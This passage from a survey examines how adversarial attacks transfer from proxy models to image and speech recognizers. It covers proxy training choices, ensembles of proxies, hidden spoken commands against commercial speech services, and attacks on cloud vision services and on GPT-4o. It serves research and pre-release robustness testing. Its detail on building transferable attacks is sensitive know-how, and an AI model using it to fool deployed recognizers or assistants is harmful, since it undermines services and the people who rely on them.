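| Target | Untargeted, loss penalty | Untargeted, score penalty | Targeted, loss penalty | Targeted, score penalty |
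|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 96.0% | 94.1% | 70.8% | 75.2% |
| VGG16 | 93.2% | 91.3% | 62.8% | 69.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 93.8% | 93.4% | 65.0% | 76.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 96.9% | 97.7% | 75.2% | 90.0% |

For untargeted attacks, the loss penalty gave the better proxy against three of the four targets, though only by a point or two. For targeted attacks, the score penalty gave the better proxy against all four, by 4 to 15 points.

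Gradient alignment may explain the reversal. The proxy's gradient had an average cosine similarity to an ordinary VGG16's gradient of 0.185 with the score penalty and 0.139 with the loss penalty. An untargeted attack can end in any wrong category, so a rough direction is often enough, while a targeted attack has to reach a specific category. The reversal may also occur because the score penalty smooths the proxy's output for every category, including the one the attacker wants. Zhang and colleagues did not test either explanation.

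### Changing one part of a recognizer at a time

Before the Wav2Vec2 results, targeted attacks had almost never transferred between speech recognizers, though they often did between image classifiers. In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2022), Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues tried to find out which parts of a recognizer made transfer so rare.

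They studied a common older design for speech recognizers, which cuts the sound into short overlapping frames and extracts features from each with a fixed procedure called MFCC. A recurrent network then processes the frames in order. The recognizer outputs a character for every frame, producing something like "nniinnee", and merges the repeats into "nine". For a targeted attack to transfer, the target has to output the right characters across all these frames.

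Their control version was a tiny recognizer for the spoken numbers one to nine. They trained five copies in exactly the same way, built targeted attacks on each copy and tried them on the other four. Then they changed one part of the design, trained five new copies and repeated the test.

| Change to the control version | Transfer rate |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Pictures of handwritten numbers instead of sound | 19% |
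| Trainable layers instead of MFCC | 60% |
| Convolutional layer instead of the recurrent network | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording instead of a character per frame | 99% |
| Vocabulary of 30 words instead of 9 | 19% |
| Four numbers in a row instead of one | 4% |

The proxies' accuracy can't explain these differences. The paper reports accuracy for every version except the one with a single label. Those versions all had accuracies between 92 and 95%, but their transfer rates ranged from 4 to 88%.

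The 4% for longer sequences is close to what we would expect if each number transferred 42% of the time, independently of the others, since all four would then transfer 0.42⁴ = 3% of the time. For a 15-word sentence, the same calculation gives about two in a million, so long sentences are very hard to transfer when only an exact match counts, even if individual words transfer fairly often. Length would matter much less under the word-level score that Olivier and colleagues used, which gives credit for a partly correct sentence.

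The drop to 19% on pictures probably comes from flattening each picture into a long sequence of numbers and processing it as if it were sound. Pictures are not inherently difficult, since an ordinary image classifier of similar size had a transfer rate of 100% on handwritten digits.

Abdullah and colleagues needed a toy speech recognizer because the transfer rate on DeepSpeech stayed at 0% whichever part they changed. Removing the recurrent network more than doubled the rate in the toy version, but no attack transferred when they trained full-size recognizers without one. If several obstacles can each stop an attack, removing only one leaves the rate at 0%.

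Toy speech recognizers may not behave like real ones. Abdullah and colleagues predicted that real recognizers would remain robust to targeted transfer because they need large vocabularies and long sequences. Wav2Vec2 has both, but targeted attacks still transferred to it. Its lack of a recurrent network or MFCC step may have helped the attacks transfer, but the more important difference is probably its self-supervised pretraining, which none of the toy versions had.

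### From Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT to Whisper

Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT choose a character for each short frame of sound. Whisper instead uses a decoder that writes the transcript piece by piece, where each piece depends partly on the earlier ones. In June 2026, Xie and colleagues tested whether untargeted attacks could transfer from the frame-by-frame models to Whisper.

Xie and colleagues' attack is meant for live speech. The attacker listens for one to four seconds, and a trained network then generates three seconds of noise to cover what the speaker says next. A language model helps by guessing the coming words. They tested twelve configurations, combining four listening times with three processing delays, and kept the noise at 20 dB. The table gives averages over all twelve.

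| Proxy | Target | Target's normal WER | WER under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 Large | HuBERT Large | 2% | 11.3% |
| HuBERT Large | Wav2Vec2 Large | 2% | 8.4% |
| Wav2Vec2 Large | Whisper-small | 4% | 4.4% |
| HuBERT Large | Whisper-small | 4% | 4.4% |

The figures are low partly because the noise covers only three seconds of each recording. Within those three seconds, HuBERT's median error rate was between 12.5 and 55.6%, depending on the configuration, while Whisper's was zero in all twelve configurations. Giving the attack the speaker's actual words in advance didn't help against Whisper. Using one fixed noise for every recording didn't help either, although that noise did transfer to HuBERT.

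Xie and colleagues suggest that Whisper's decoder uses the surrounding words to repair the damaged part. Whisper also converts sound to a spectrogram first, while Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT take the raw waveform, so noise that exploits the waveform models may not affect Whisper the same way. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not include an attack built directly on Whisper, so we can't tell whether the noise failed to transfer or Whisper would resist this kind of attack even from an attacker with full access.

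The 2022 results also cast doubt on whether a decoder is enough protection. Speech2Text also has a decoder, but attacks built on Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT reached an untargeted score of 63% on it, with noise at only a tenth of the energy. Those attacks covered the whole recording, which the attacker had in advance.

### Wav2Vec2 or HuBERT as the proxy

Xie and colleagues conclude that Wav2Vec2 is a better proxy than HuBERT, whereas HuBERT Large was the best proxy in 2022. For the large versions of these two models, Olivier and colleagues measured a character-level targeted success rate of 71.8% when attacks were transferred from HuBERT to Wav2Vec2 and 49.3% in the other direction.

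Xie and colleagues think Wav2Vec2's pretraining gives it features that other models are more likely to share, but they have not tested this. Pretraining alone can't explain why the ranking reversed, since the models had the same pretraining in both studies. The goal changed from making the model transcribe a chosen sentence to causing errors, and the 2026 attack used louder noise on a shorter stretch of speech that the attacker had not yet heard.

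In the 2026 results, Wav2Vec2 was the better proxy in eight of the twelve configurations and HuBERT in four. Most of Wav2Vec2's average advantage comes from the configurations with no processing delay, which a real attacker could not achieve. With a delay of half a second or a second, the averages were 9.6% for attacks from Wav2Vec2 and 8.8% for those from HuBERT. The 2022 gap of more than 22 points is much larger, so HuBERT's advantage for targeted attacks is better supported than Wav2Vec2's for untargeted ones.

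### From Whisper to other recognizers

Another paper from June 2026, *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues), found substantial transfer between families, this time with Whisper-small as the proxy. The attack used WavLM to turn a recording into internal features, then altered those features, rather than adding noise to the sound, to increase Whisper-small's errors. A vocoder, a network that generates sound from features, turned the altered features back into speech.

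The altered speech gave Whisper-small a word error rate of 75.4%, compared with 4.8% on the original recordings. It also transferred to Whisper-large (53.0%), Wav2Vec2 (42.1%) and HuBERT (39.8%). Ten volunteers who transcribed the altered speech got only 5.5% of the words wrong. Liao and colleagues used Whisper-small to build ordinary attacks, which change the sound directly. Most of these transferred poorly to Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT.

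The two June papers differ in nearly every respect that affects transfer.

| | Xie and colleagues | Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Wav2Vec2 or HuBERT | Whisper-small |
| Target in the other family | Whisper-small | Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT |
| What the attacker knows | The first few seconds | The whole recording |
| What the attack changes | Three seconds of sound | Features of the whole recording |
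| Limit on the change | Noise at 20 dB | Size of the change in features, with checks on sound quality |
| WER on that target | 4.4%, normally 4% | About 40% |

Both papers measure untargeted success by WER, but they test transfer in opposite directions, and transfer is often asymmetric. Their budgets also can't be converted into one another. A vocoder regenerates the entire waveform, so the result can differ a lot from the original in decibels and still sound almost the same. Liao and colleagues say that exactly matching the budgets of such different attacks would not be meaningful.

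The results therefore don't conflict. Where they are most comparable, they mostly agree, since ordinary changes to the waveform seldom transferred between the families in either direction. Running the feature-based attack with Wav2Vec2 as the proxy and Whisper as the target would be necessary to test whether attacks transfer less easily to Whisper.

It is also unclear how much of the transfer Liao and colleagues found is due to Whisper as a proxy. The attack searches among WavLM's features, and WavLM has self-supervised pretraining, like the targets Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, so the attacker is in effect using a second model related to the targets. Running the recording through the process without the attack gave a WER of only 6.6%, so the vocoder itself does little damage, but the paper does not report this check separately for Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT.

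The best attack also depends on whether the target has been hardened. The most effective attack on the ordinary Whisper-small was a short universal sound played before the speech, which raised the WER to 99.5%. Against four adversarially trained versions of the same model, the WER under this attack was only about 6%, compared with 67 to 71% under the feature-based attack. An attacker who compared methods only on the undefended proxy would have chosen the universal sound, which fails on the defended targets.

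### Small and large budgets

The best proxy can also depend on the perturbation budget, because alignment matters most when the attack changes the input only slightly, and smoothness matters more when the change is larger.

Two proxies that Zhang and colleagues trained on the ten-category subset of ImageNet illustrate this. One used sharpness-aware training, which mainly improves alignment, and the other used adversarial training, which mainly improves smoothness. The table gives their untargeted success rates at three budgets, each twice the one before.

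| Budget | VGG16, sharpness-aware proxy | VGG16, adversarially trained proxy | DenseNet-121, sharpness-aware proxy | DenseNet-121, adversarially trained proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 22.8% | 14.7% | 29.7% | 20.5% |
| Medium | 58.7% | 52.1% | 72.8% | 68.7% |
| Large | 91.4% | 96.5% | 97.1% | 98.8% |

Against both targets, the sharpness-aware proxy did better at the small and medium budgets, while the adversarially trained proxy did better at the large budget. Against two other targets, the adversarially trained proxy did better at all three budgets, so the budget at which the ranking changes depends on the target.

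Across all the proxies, the shift from alignment towards smoothness was clear on CIFAR-10 but weaker on the ImageNet subset. For a DenseNet-121 target on that subset, the correlation between alignment and attack success stayed at about 0.86 as the budget grew, while the correlation between smoothness and success rose only from 0.46 to 0.49.

In speech, louder noise did not make up for an unsuitable proxy. When Olivier and colleagues used it against the four target recognizers without self-supervised pretraining, targeted success fell from 6–8% to 1–4%. Perhaps the proxies' gradients were almost perpendicular to the targets', so a longer step brought the output no closer to the attacker's sentence. This is a guess, because nobody has measured how well these recognizers' gradients align.

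## What proxy choice means for attacks on deployed systems

Companies that sell image or speech recognition as a cloud service rarely publish their models' architecture or training data. An attacker therefore can't deliberately match a proxy to such a target, and researchers can't measure how well the two models' gradients align. Both can only send altered inputs to the service and see what it returns.

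### Four cloud vision services

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, attacked the image services of Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. One task was to name the object in a photograph. The other was to classify a face as male or female, which Google's service did not offer. For each task, they combined various proxies with nine attack methods to get 180 settings, and applied each setting to 200 pictures, producing 36,000 altered pictures. The proxies differed in architecture, depth, whether they started from a pretrained network, and whether their training data included augmented or adversarial pictures.

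These attacks are harder to score than laboratory tests because a cloud service returns several labels with confidence scores, and its vocabulary differs from the proxy's. A picture of a baseball may come back as "sports", for example. Mao and colleagues listed the acceptable labels for each category by hand and ignored labels with low confidence. They counted a picture as misclassified if the service no longer gave any acceptable label for the true object, and as matched if the service gave the same wrong answer as the proxy. The first measure corresponds to untargeted success and the second roughly to targeted success.

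Averaged over all settings, Google misclassified 23% of the altered object pictures, Baidu 19%, Amazon 7% and Alibaba 6%. These figures include any pictures that the service would have misclassified without an attack. The four services were about equally accurate on ordinary pictures, so a customer could not have guessed from their accuracy which one was most vulnerable to these attacks.

Pretraining made the proxies about 5% more accurate but hardly changed how well their attacks transferred. On objects, it lowered the misclassification rate by 1.8 percentage points and raised the matching rate by 2.0. On faces, it raised both kinds of error, by 1.9 points for women and 1.3 for men. If accuracy made a proxy more like the target in general, both object measures should have risen. Mao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a pretrained proxy gives a better direction towards a particular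 category, which helps a targeted attack, but that its boundaries are in different places from the target's.

Depth had no clear effect on objects, where ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers did equally well. On faces, the 18-layer network beat the 50-layer one by about two points. Among VGG proxies, the 16-layer version raised the misclassification rate by 7.8 points compared with the 11-layer version, while the 13- and 19-layer versions brought no improvement. Mao and colleagues conclude that a proxy of the right depth beats both simpler and deeper ones. But if moderate depth were the reason, the 13- and 19-layer versions should also have beaten the 11-layer one, so the result could easily be peculiar to the 16-layer network.

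No architecture family was consistently best, and the effects of a proxy's properties combined irregularly. For images of objects, for example, combining pretraining with data augmentation worked less well than their separate effects would predict. The same combination worked better than predicted when the attack made the service classify men as women. Mao and colleagues call these interactions "highly chaotic" and conclude that finding a good proxy takes trial and error.

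Their regressions also show that all of this mattered much less than the target and the attack method. The table gives the share of the variation in success that each factor explained.

| Factor | Objects misclassified | Objects matched | Women classified as men | Men classified as women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which service | 64.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% | 35.2% |
| Proxy's pretraining and training data | 1.1% | 4.8% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
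| Attack method | 24.3% | 15.7% | 34.0% | 13.6% |
| Proxy's depth | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| Interactions between proxy properties | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The experiment is weak evidence that the choice of proxy hardly matters to an attacker. Mao and colleagues used only ResNets as proxies in these regressions and trained them on small datasets. They also used perturbations large enough to leave some visible noise, and they describe the experiment as a stress test. When they replaced the gradient attack with random noise, redrawn until the proxy made a mistake, Google misclassified 39.1% of pictures and Alibaba 25.4%, well above the averages for the gradient attacks. If undirected noise fools a service that often, a test with perturbations that large is a poor way to find out which proxy gives the best direction.

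### Better proxies against the same services

Zhang and colleagues later attacked three of these services using Mao and colleagues' code, but with the proxies they had trained on the ten-category subset of ImageNet. The training of these proxies varied much more than that of Mao and colleagues' proxies. The table gives untargeted success rates at the larger of two budgets.

| Proxy's training | Amazon | Baidu | Alibaba |
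|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix augmentation | 10.8% | 35.0% | 29.2% |
| Ordinary | 13.4% | 53.8% | 52.2% |
| Stronger adversarial training | 16.0% | 53.4% | 60.0% |
| Sharpness-aware | 16.4% | 59.2% | 68.2% |
| Mild adversarial training | 24.0% | 60.4% | 82.6% |
| Sharpness-aware plus a penalty on input gradients | 28.4% | 63.8% | 93.4% |

The choice of proxy made a large difference against deployed systems, and the pattern was much the same as in the laboratory. CutMix made the proxy worse, mild adversarial training helped more than strong, and the combination that made the proxy both smooth and well aligned worked best. Against Alibaba, attacks from the best proxy succeeded more than three times as often as those from the worst.

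Zhang and colleagues say this contradicts the 2022 study by Mao and colleagues, which found no strong link between transfer and either augmentation or adversarial training, but the two studies tested different things. Mao and colleagues augmented their images with rotations, flips and small colour changes, which don't alter the labels, whereas CutMix and Mixup do. Zhang and colleagues found that changing the labels damaged gradient alignment most. Mao and colleagues also used only one form of adversarial training, so they could not have seen transfer rise with a little of it and fall with more.

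The targeted results need more caution. At the smaller budget, targeted success against Amazon was between 20% and 29% with every proxy, while untargeted success was only 8% to 11%. Targeted success can be higher because the service returns several labels, and the attacker's label can appear beside the correct one. Since good and bad proxies had such similar rates, most of these successes were probably coincidental matches. Against Alibaba, where targeted success ranged from 1% to 10%, the best proxy had a real advantage.

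### Commercial speech recognizers

*Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods* (Guo, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that hides spoken commands in short music clips, and tests it on the speech recognizers of Alibaba, iFlytek and Baidu. The attack builds the clips using three open recognizers, DeepSpeech, Kaldi and Lingvo, together as proxies. At each step, one version follows the gradient of a randomly chosen proxy, while the other follows an average of the proxies' gradients, weighted so that a proxy with unusually large gradients doesn't dominate.

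With random selection, the services transcribed the hidden command from 14, 12 and 15 clips out of 20, or 68% overall. With the weighted average, they transcribed it from 58%. Chance could easily produce that gap of six clips in 60. Earlier attacks that used only one of the three proxies worked on at most 8 clips out of 20 on any of these services.

Guo and colleagues never varied the number of proxies, so their results don't show how much it contributed. Their attack also included noise, momentum, and dropout applied to the sound. In a separate test, apparently with Kaldi as the only proxy, dropout alone raised the number of successful clips across the three services from 5 to 36 out of 60. They checked the services' transcripts while building those clips, so this was not a pure transfer attack, but they did so both with and without dropout. A single proxy with dropout may therefore account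 for much of what the three proxies achieved together.

*Whispering Under the Eaves* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses transfer defensively. Its system, AudioShield, alters a person's speech during a call so that an eavesdropper's software can't transcribe it but the person at the other end can still understand it. The speaker doesn't know which software the eavesdropper uses, so the alteration has to work on any speech recognizer. AudioShield encodes the speech as features, adds a perturbation prepared in advance, and turns the result back into sound.

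AudioShield used only one proxy, Deep Speech 2, a speech recognizer from 2016. Jin and colleagues counted a recording as protected if the service got at least half of the characters wrong. By that measure, AudioShield protected 91% of recordings from Google's recognizer, 78% from Amazon's, 80% from iFlytek's and 81% from Alibaba's. It also protected 85% from Whisper-large-v3. Xie and colleagues' attack, which changed only a few seconds of each recording, had failed against a smaller Whisper model.

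A proxy much older and less trained than its targets can thus be good enough for an untargeted attack. Jin and colleagues tried no other proxy, so a better recognizer might have worked even better. But three earlier methods using the same proxy protected only 31%, 31% and 63% of recordings against Google, so the weakness of those attacks was not all due to the proxy.

Some of AudioShield's success may not depend on the proxy. Regenerating speech from features can damage it, and the main results do not test regeneration without the perturbation. The altered speech also sounded noticeably worse. It scored 2.45 on an automatic quality measure that runs from 1 to 5, compared with 3.99 for the original recordings, and human listeners rated a few samples at 2.91. Jin and colleagues left out recordings for which a service returned nothing. An eavesdropper would presumably count these as protected,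 but the missing output may also be a sign that the service detected something odd.

### Several proxies or one good one

Attackers who don't know the target often build an input on several proxies at once, looking for a change that raises the sum of the proxies' losses. The gradient of that sum is the sum of the separate gradients, which reinforce each other in directions that raise every proxy's loss and tend to cancel in directions specific to one proxy.

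A simple model shows how much this could help. Suppose every model's gradient has length 1, and the cosine between any two of them, including the target's, is c. If the attacker averages the gradients of T proxies, the cosine between that average and the target's gradient is

c√T / √(1 + (T − 1)c).

With c = 0.141, the average that Zhang and colleagues measured between two ordinary image classifiers, the formula gives these values.

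| Number of proxies | Cosine with the target's gradient |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.141 |
| 3 | 0.216 |
| 4 | 0.236 |
| 16 | 0.320 |
| 64 | 0.359 |
| No limit | 0.375 |

The first few proxies help most, and adding more can never raise the cosine above √c. The single proxy that Zhang and colleagues trained to be smooth and well aligned reached a cosine of 0.219, about what the formula gives for three ordinary proxies together. Its smoothness would also help, but the formula doesn't account for that.

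The proxies also have to differ from one another, because averaging doesn't cancel the quirks they share. Suppose an attacker collects many fine-tuned copies of one public model. The copies share most of their quirks, and their gradients have a cosine of 0.8 with each other but only 0.141 with the target's. Averaging any number of them raises the cosine with the target to at most 0.141/√0.8, or about 0.158.

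Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, tested how far this goes with real models. They collected 64 public image classifiers, from the old AlexNet to recent vision transformers, drew random groups of 1 to 64, and used each group for targeted attacks on classifiers outside the collection. Success rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of proxies:

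success rate = α · log T + C.

Here α and C are constants that depend on the target and the attacker's goal. Under this rule, each doubling of the number of proxies raises the success rate by the same amount. If going from one proxy to two adds 5 percentage points, going from 32 to 64 also adds 5, but the attacker needs 32 more models instead of one. The rule must eventually fail, since a success rate can't exceed 100%.

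Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect attacks to improve with more proxies. If the proxies and the target are independent random draws from the same population of models, an input built on T proxies approaches the best possible input for the whole population, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. A larger opinion poll is more accurate for the same reason. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their models were not independent draws, because all of them had learned from ImageNet. A commercial model trained on private data might lie outside the population that public models represent, and adding more public models would not fix that.

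Simply averaging the gradients of many proxies can also fail. Liu and colleagues found that with a common attack method, the gradients conflicted more as the group grew, until they nearly cancelled out and the attack stopped making progress. Methods that favour directions on which the proxies agree avoided this. With such a method, larger groups of ordinary proxies also raised success against defended targets, by more than 20% for adversarially trained classifiers and by more than 70% for a defence that tries to remove the perturbation before classifying the picture.

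The success of small groups varied a lot depending on which models they contained. So an attacker with two or three proxies has to choose them well, while one with dozens can rely more on the average.

The same method worked on commercial systems that describe pictures in words. Liu and colleagues used a group of CLIP encoders, which are networks trained on pictures and captions from the web. They report success rates above 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, and above 80% against other commercial systems. Those models are now old, and the figures don't carry over to current ones. But the results show that the targets' size and secrecy gave them little protection against attacks built with much smaller public models.

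*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) found a similar benefit when it compared groups of 4, 10 and 20 proxies, but its attack also queried the target and adjusted each proxy's weight according to the answers. With 20 proxies, targeted attacks succeeded almost every time within 50 queries. An attacker who can make a few queries doesn't have to know in advance which proxy is best, because they can learn it from the target's answers.

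Better proxies can still help more than additional ones. Zhang and colleagues compared single proxies with groups of snapshots they took of a network during extra training. The table shows the results of targeted attacks on a DenseNet-121 at the smaller of two budgets.

| Proxy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 36.4% |
| Snapshots of an ordinary network | 53.4% |
| One smooth, well-aligned network | 64.5% |
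| Snapshots of a smooth, well-aligned network, with the same kind of training throughout | 70.0% |

The single good proxy beat the group of ordinary ones by 11 points, and a group of good ones did even better. Snapshots of one network are similar, so the comparison probably understates what a group of separately trained ordinary networks could do. The results still show that adding proxies and improving them are separate ways to strengthen an attack.

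An attacker can also make one proxy behave more like other models. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (European Conference on Computer Vision, 2024) fine-tunes a proxy to make its predictions agree more closely with those of a separately trained network. Attacks built on the adjusted proxy transfer better. The second network is needed only during fine-tuning, so each attack takes no more computation than with an ordinary proxy. Zhang and colleagues suspect that sharpness-aware training has a similar effect without a second network, because in theory it makes one model stand in for a distribution of models. They describe this explanation as speculative.

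### Whether to disclose a defence

Adversarial training makes a target harder to attack, but a similarly trained proxy overcomes much of that resistance. Companies therefore have a reason not to disclose whether they use adversarial training. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* studies this as a game in which the company chooses whether to defend its model and the attacker chooses whether to use a defended proxy. Across a large set of models, attackers did better when their choice matched the company's. The paper concludes that knowing only whether a model is defended can sometimes be enough to weaken its security.

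An invented example shows where the advantage comes from. Suppose attacks succeed at these rates.

| | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proxy | 60% | 10% |
| Defended proxy | 40% | 30% |

Suppose also that the defence makes the model less accurate for ordinary customers, and that the company considers this as bad as 20 extra points of successful attacks. If the company discloses whether it defends the model, the attacker picks a proxy to match. The company's total loss is 60 points without the defence and 30 + 20 = 50 with it, so the company defends.

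If the company keeps its choice secret and decides by tossing a coin, the attacker succeeds 35% of the time with either proxy. The defence adds an average of 10 points to the company's loss, for a total of 45, which is 5 points lower than it would be without secrecy.

That gain is small, and it depends on the attacker being unable to guess the target's defence. An attacker who expects any serious company to defend its model will use a defended proxy anyway. The gain also disappears when one kind of proxy is better against every target, as adversarially trained proxies were in Awad and colleagues' comparison, because an attacker would then use that kind without knowing anything about the target. The results with large groups of proxies suggest that attackers can sometimes defeat a defence without matching it.

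If a company fine-tunes a public model, naming that model may be a more damaging disclosure, because an attacker can then use it as a proxy. In Nafez and colleagues' experiments, attacks made with this kind of proxy left undefended private recognizers almost unusable.

### Testing a model before release

Developers can also use proxies to find out how exposed a model is before they release it. Cox and Bunzel proposed testing with at least one similar and one dissimilar proxy for this purpose. But their measure of similarity predicts transfer so poorly that a developer who picks two proxies this way could easily miss a proxy whose attacks do transfer.

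A developer has better information than an outside attacker because they know the target's gradients and can calculate directly how well each public model's gradients align with them. They could therefore start a test with the public models that align best, then add smooth and mildly robust proxies, combinations of proxies, and the base model if there is one. No study has yet compared such a selection with Cox and Bunzel's.

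A successful attack from one proxy shows the developer that the model has a weakness, but a failed attack shows only that this proxy, with this method and budget, did not expose one. At the smaller budget in Zhang and colleagues' cloud tests, attacks from an ordinary proxy fooled Alibaba's service 18.6% of the time and Baidu's 30.0%. With the best proxy, the figures were 55.8% and 54.2%. Testing with the ordinary proxy alone would have underestimated Alibaba's exposure by a factor of three and wrongly made its service look more robust than Baidu's.

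Testing with too few proxies can also hide how vulnerable models are and how much they differ. Liu and colleagues used image classifiers as proxies to attack three open models that describe pictures. With few proxies, all three models appeared highly robust. With more proxies, attacks succeeded more often against each model, but at very different rates.

Small samples add to the uncertainty. Guo and colleagues tried 20 adversarial inputs on each service. If none of 20 inputs succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. A rate that high would be a serious weakness in a service that handles millions of requests.

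Tests of a defence have the same problem, because a defence that stops one attack may not stop another. Guo and colleagues found that reducing the sampling rate cut their attack to at most 2 successes in 20 on each service. When Jin and colleagues tried a milder reduction against AudioShield, AudioShield still protected about 89% of recordings from Google's recognizer. The different sampling rates and the attackers' different goals may each explain part of this. A hidden command has to survive the processing intact, while further damage to the sound can help an attack that only has to ruin the transcript.

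As of December 2026, attackers and testers can download a wide range of capable models with open weights. They can therefore assemble a varied group of proxies more easily, and a private system is more likely to be a fine-tuned version of a model anyone can get. But a model's general ability is a poor guide to its value as a proxy, as the pretrained networks in Mao and colleagues' study and the old recognizer used in AudioShield show. A developer who tests only with the most capable open model may leave out the one most useful to an attacker.
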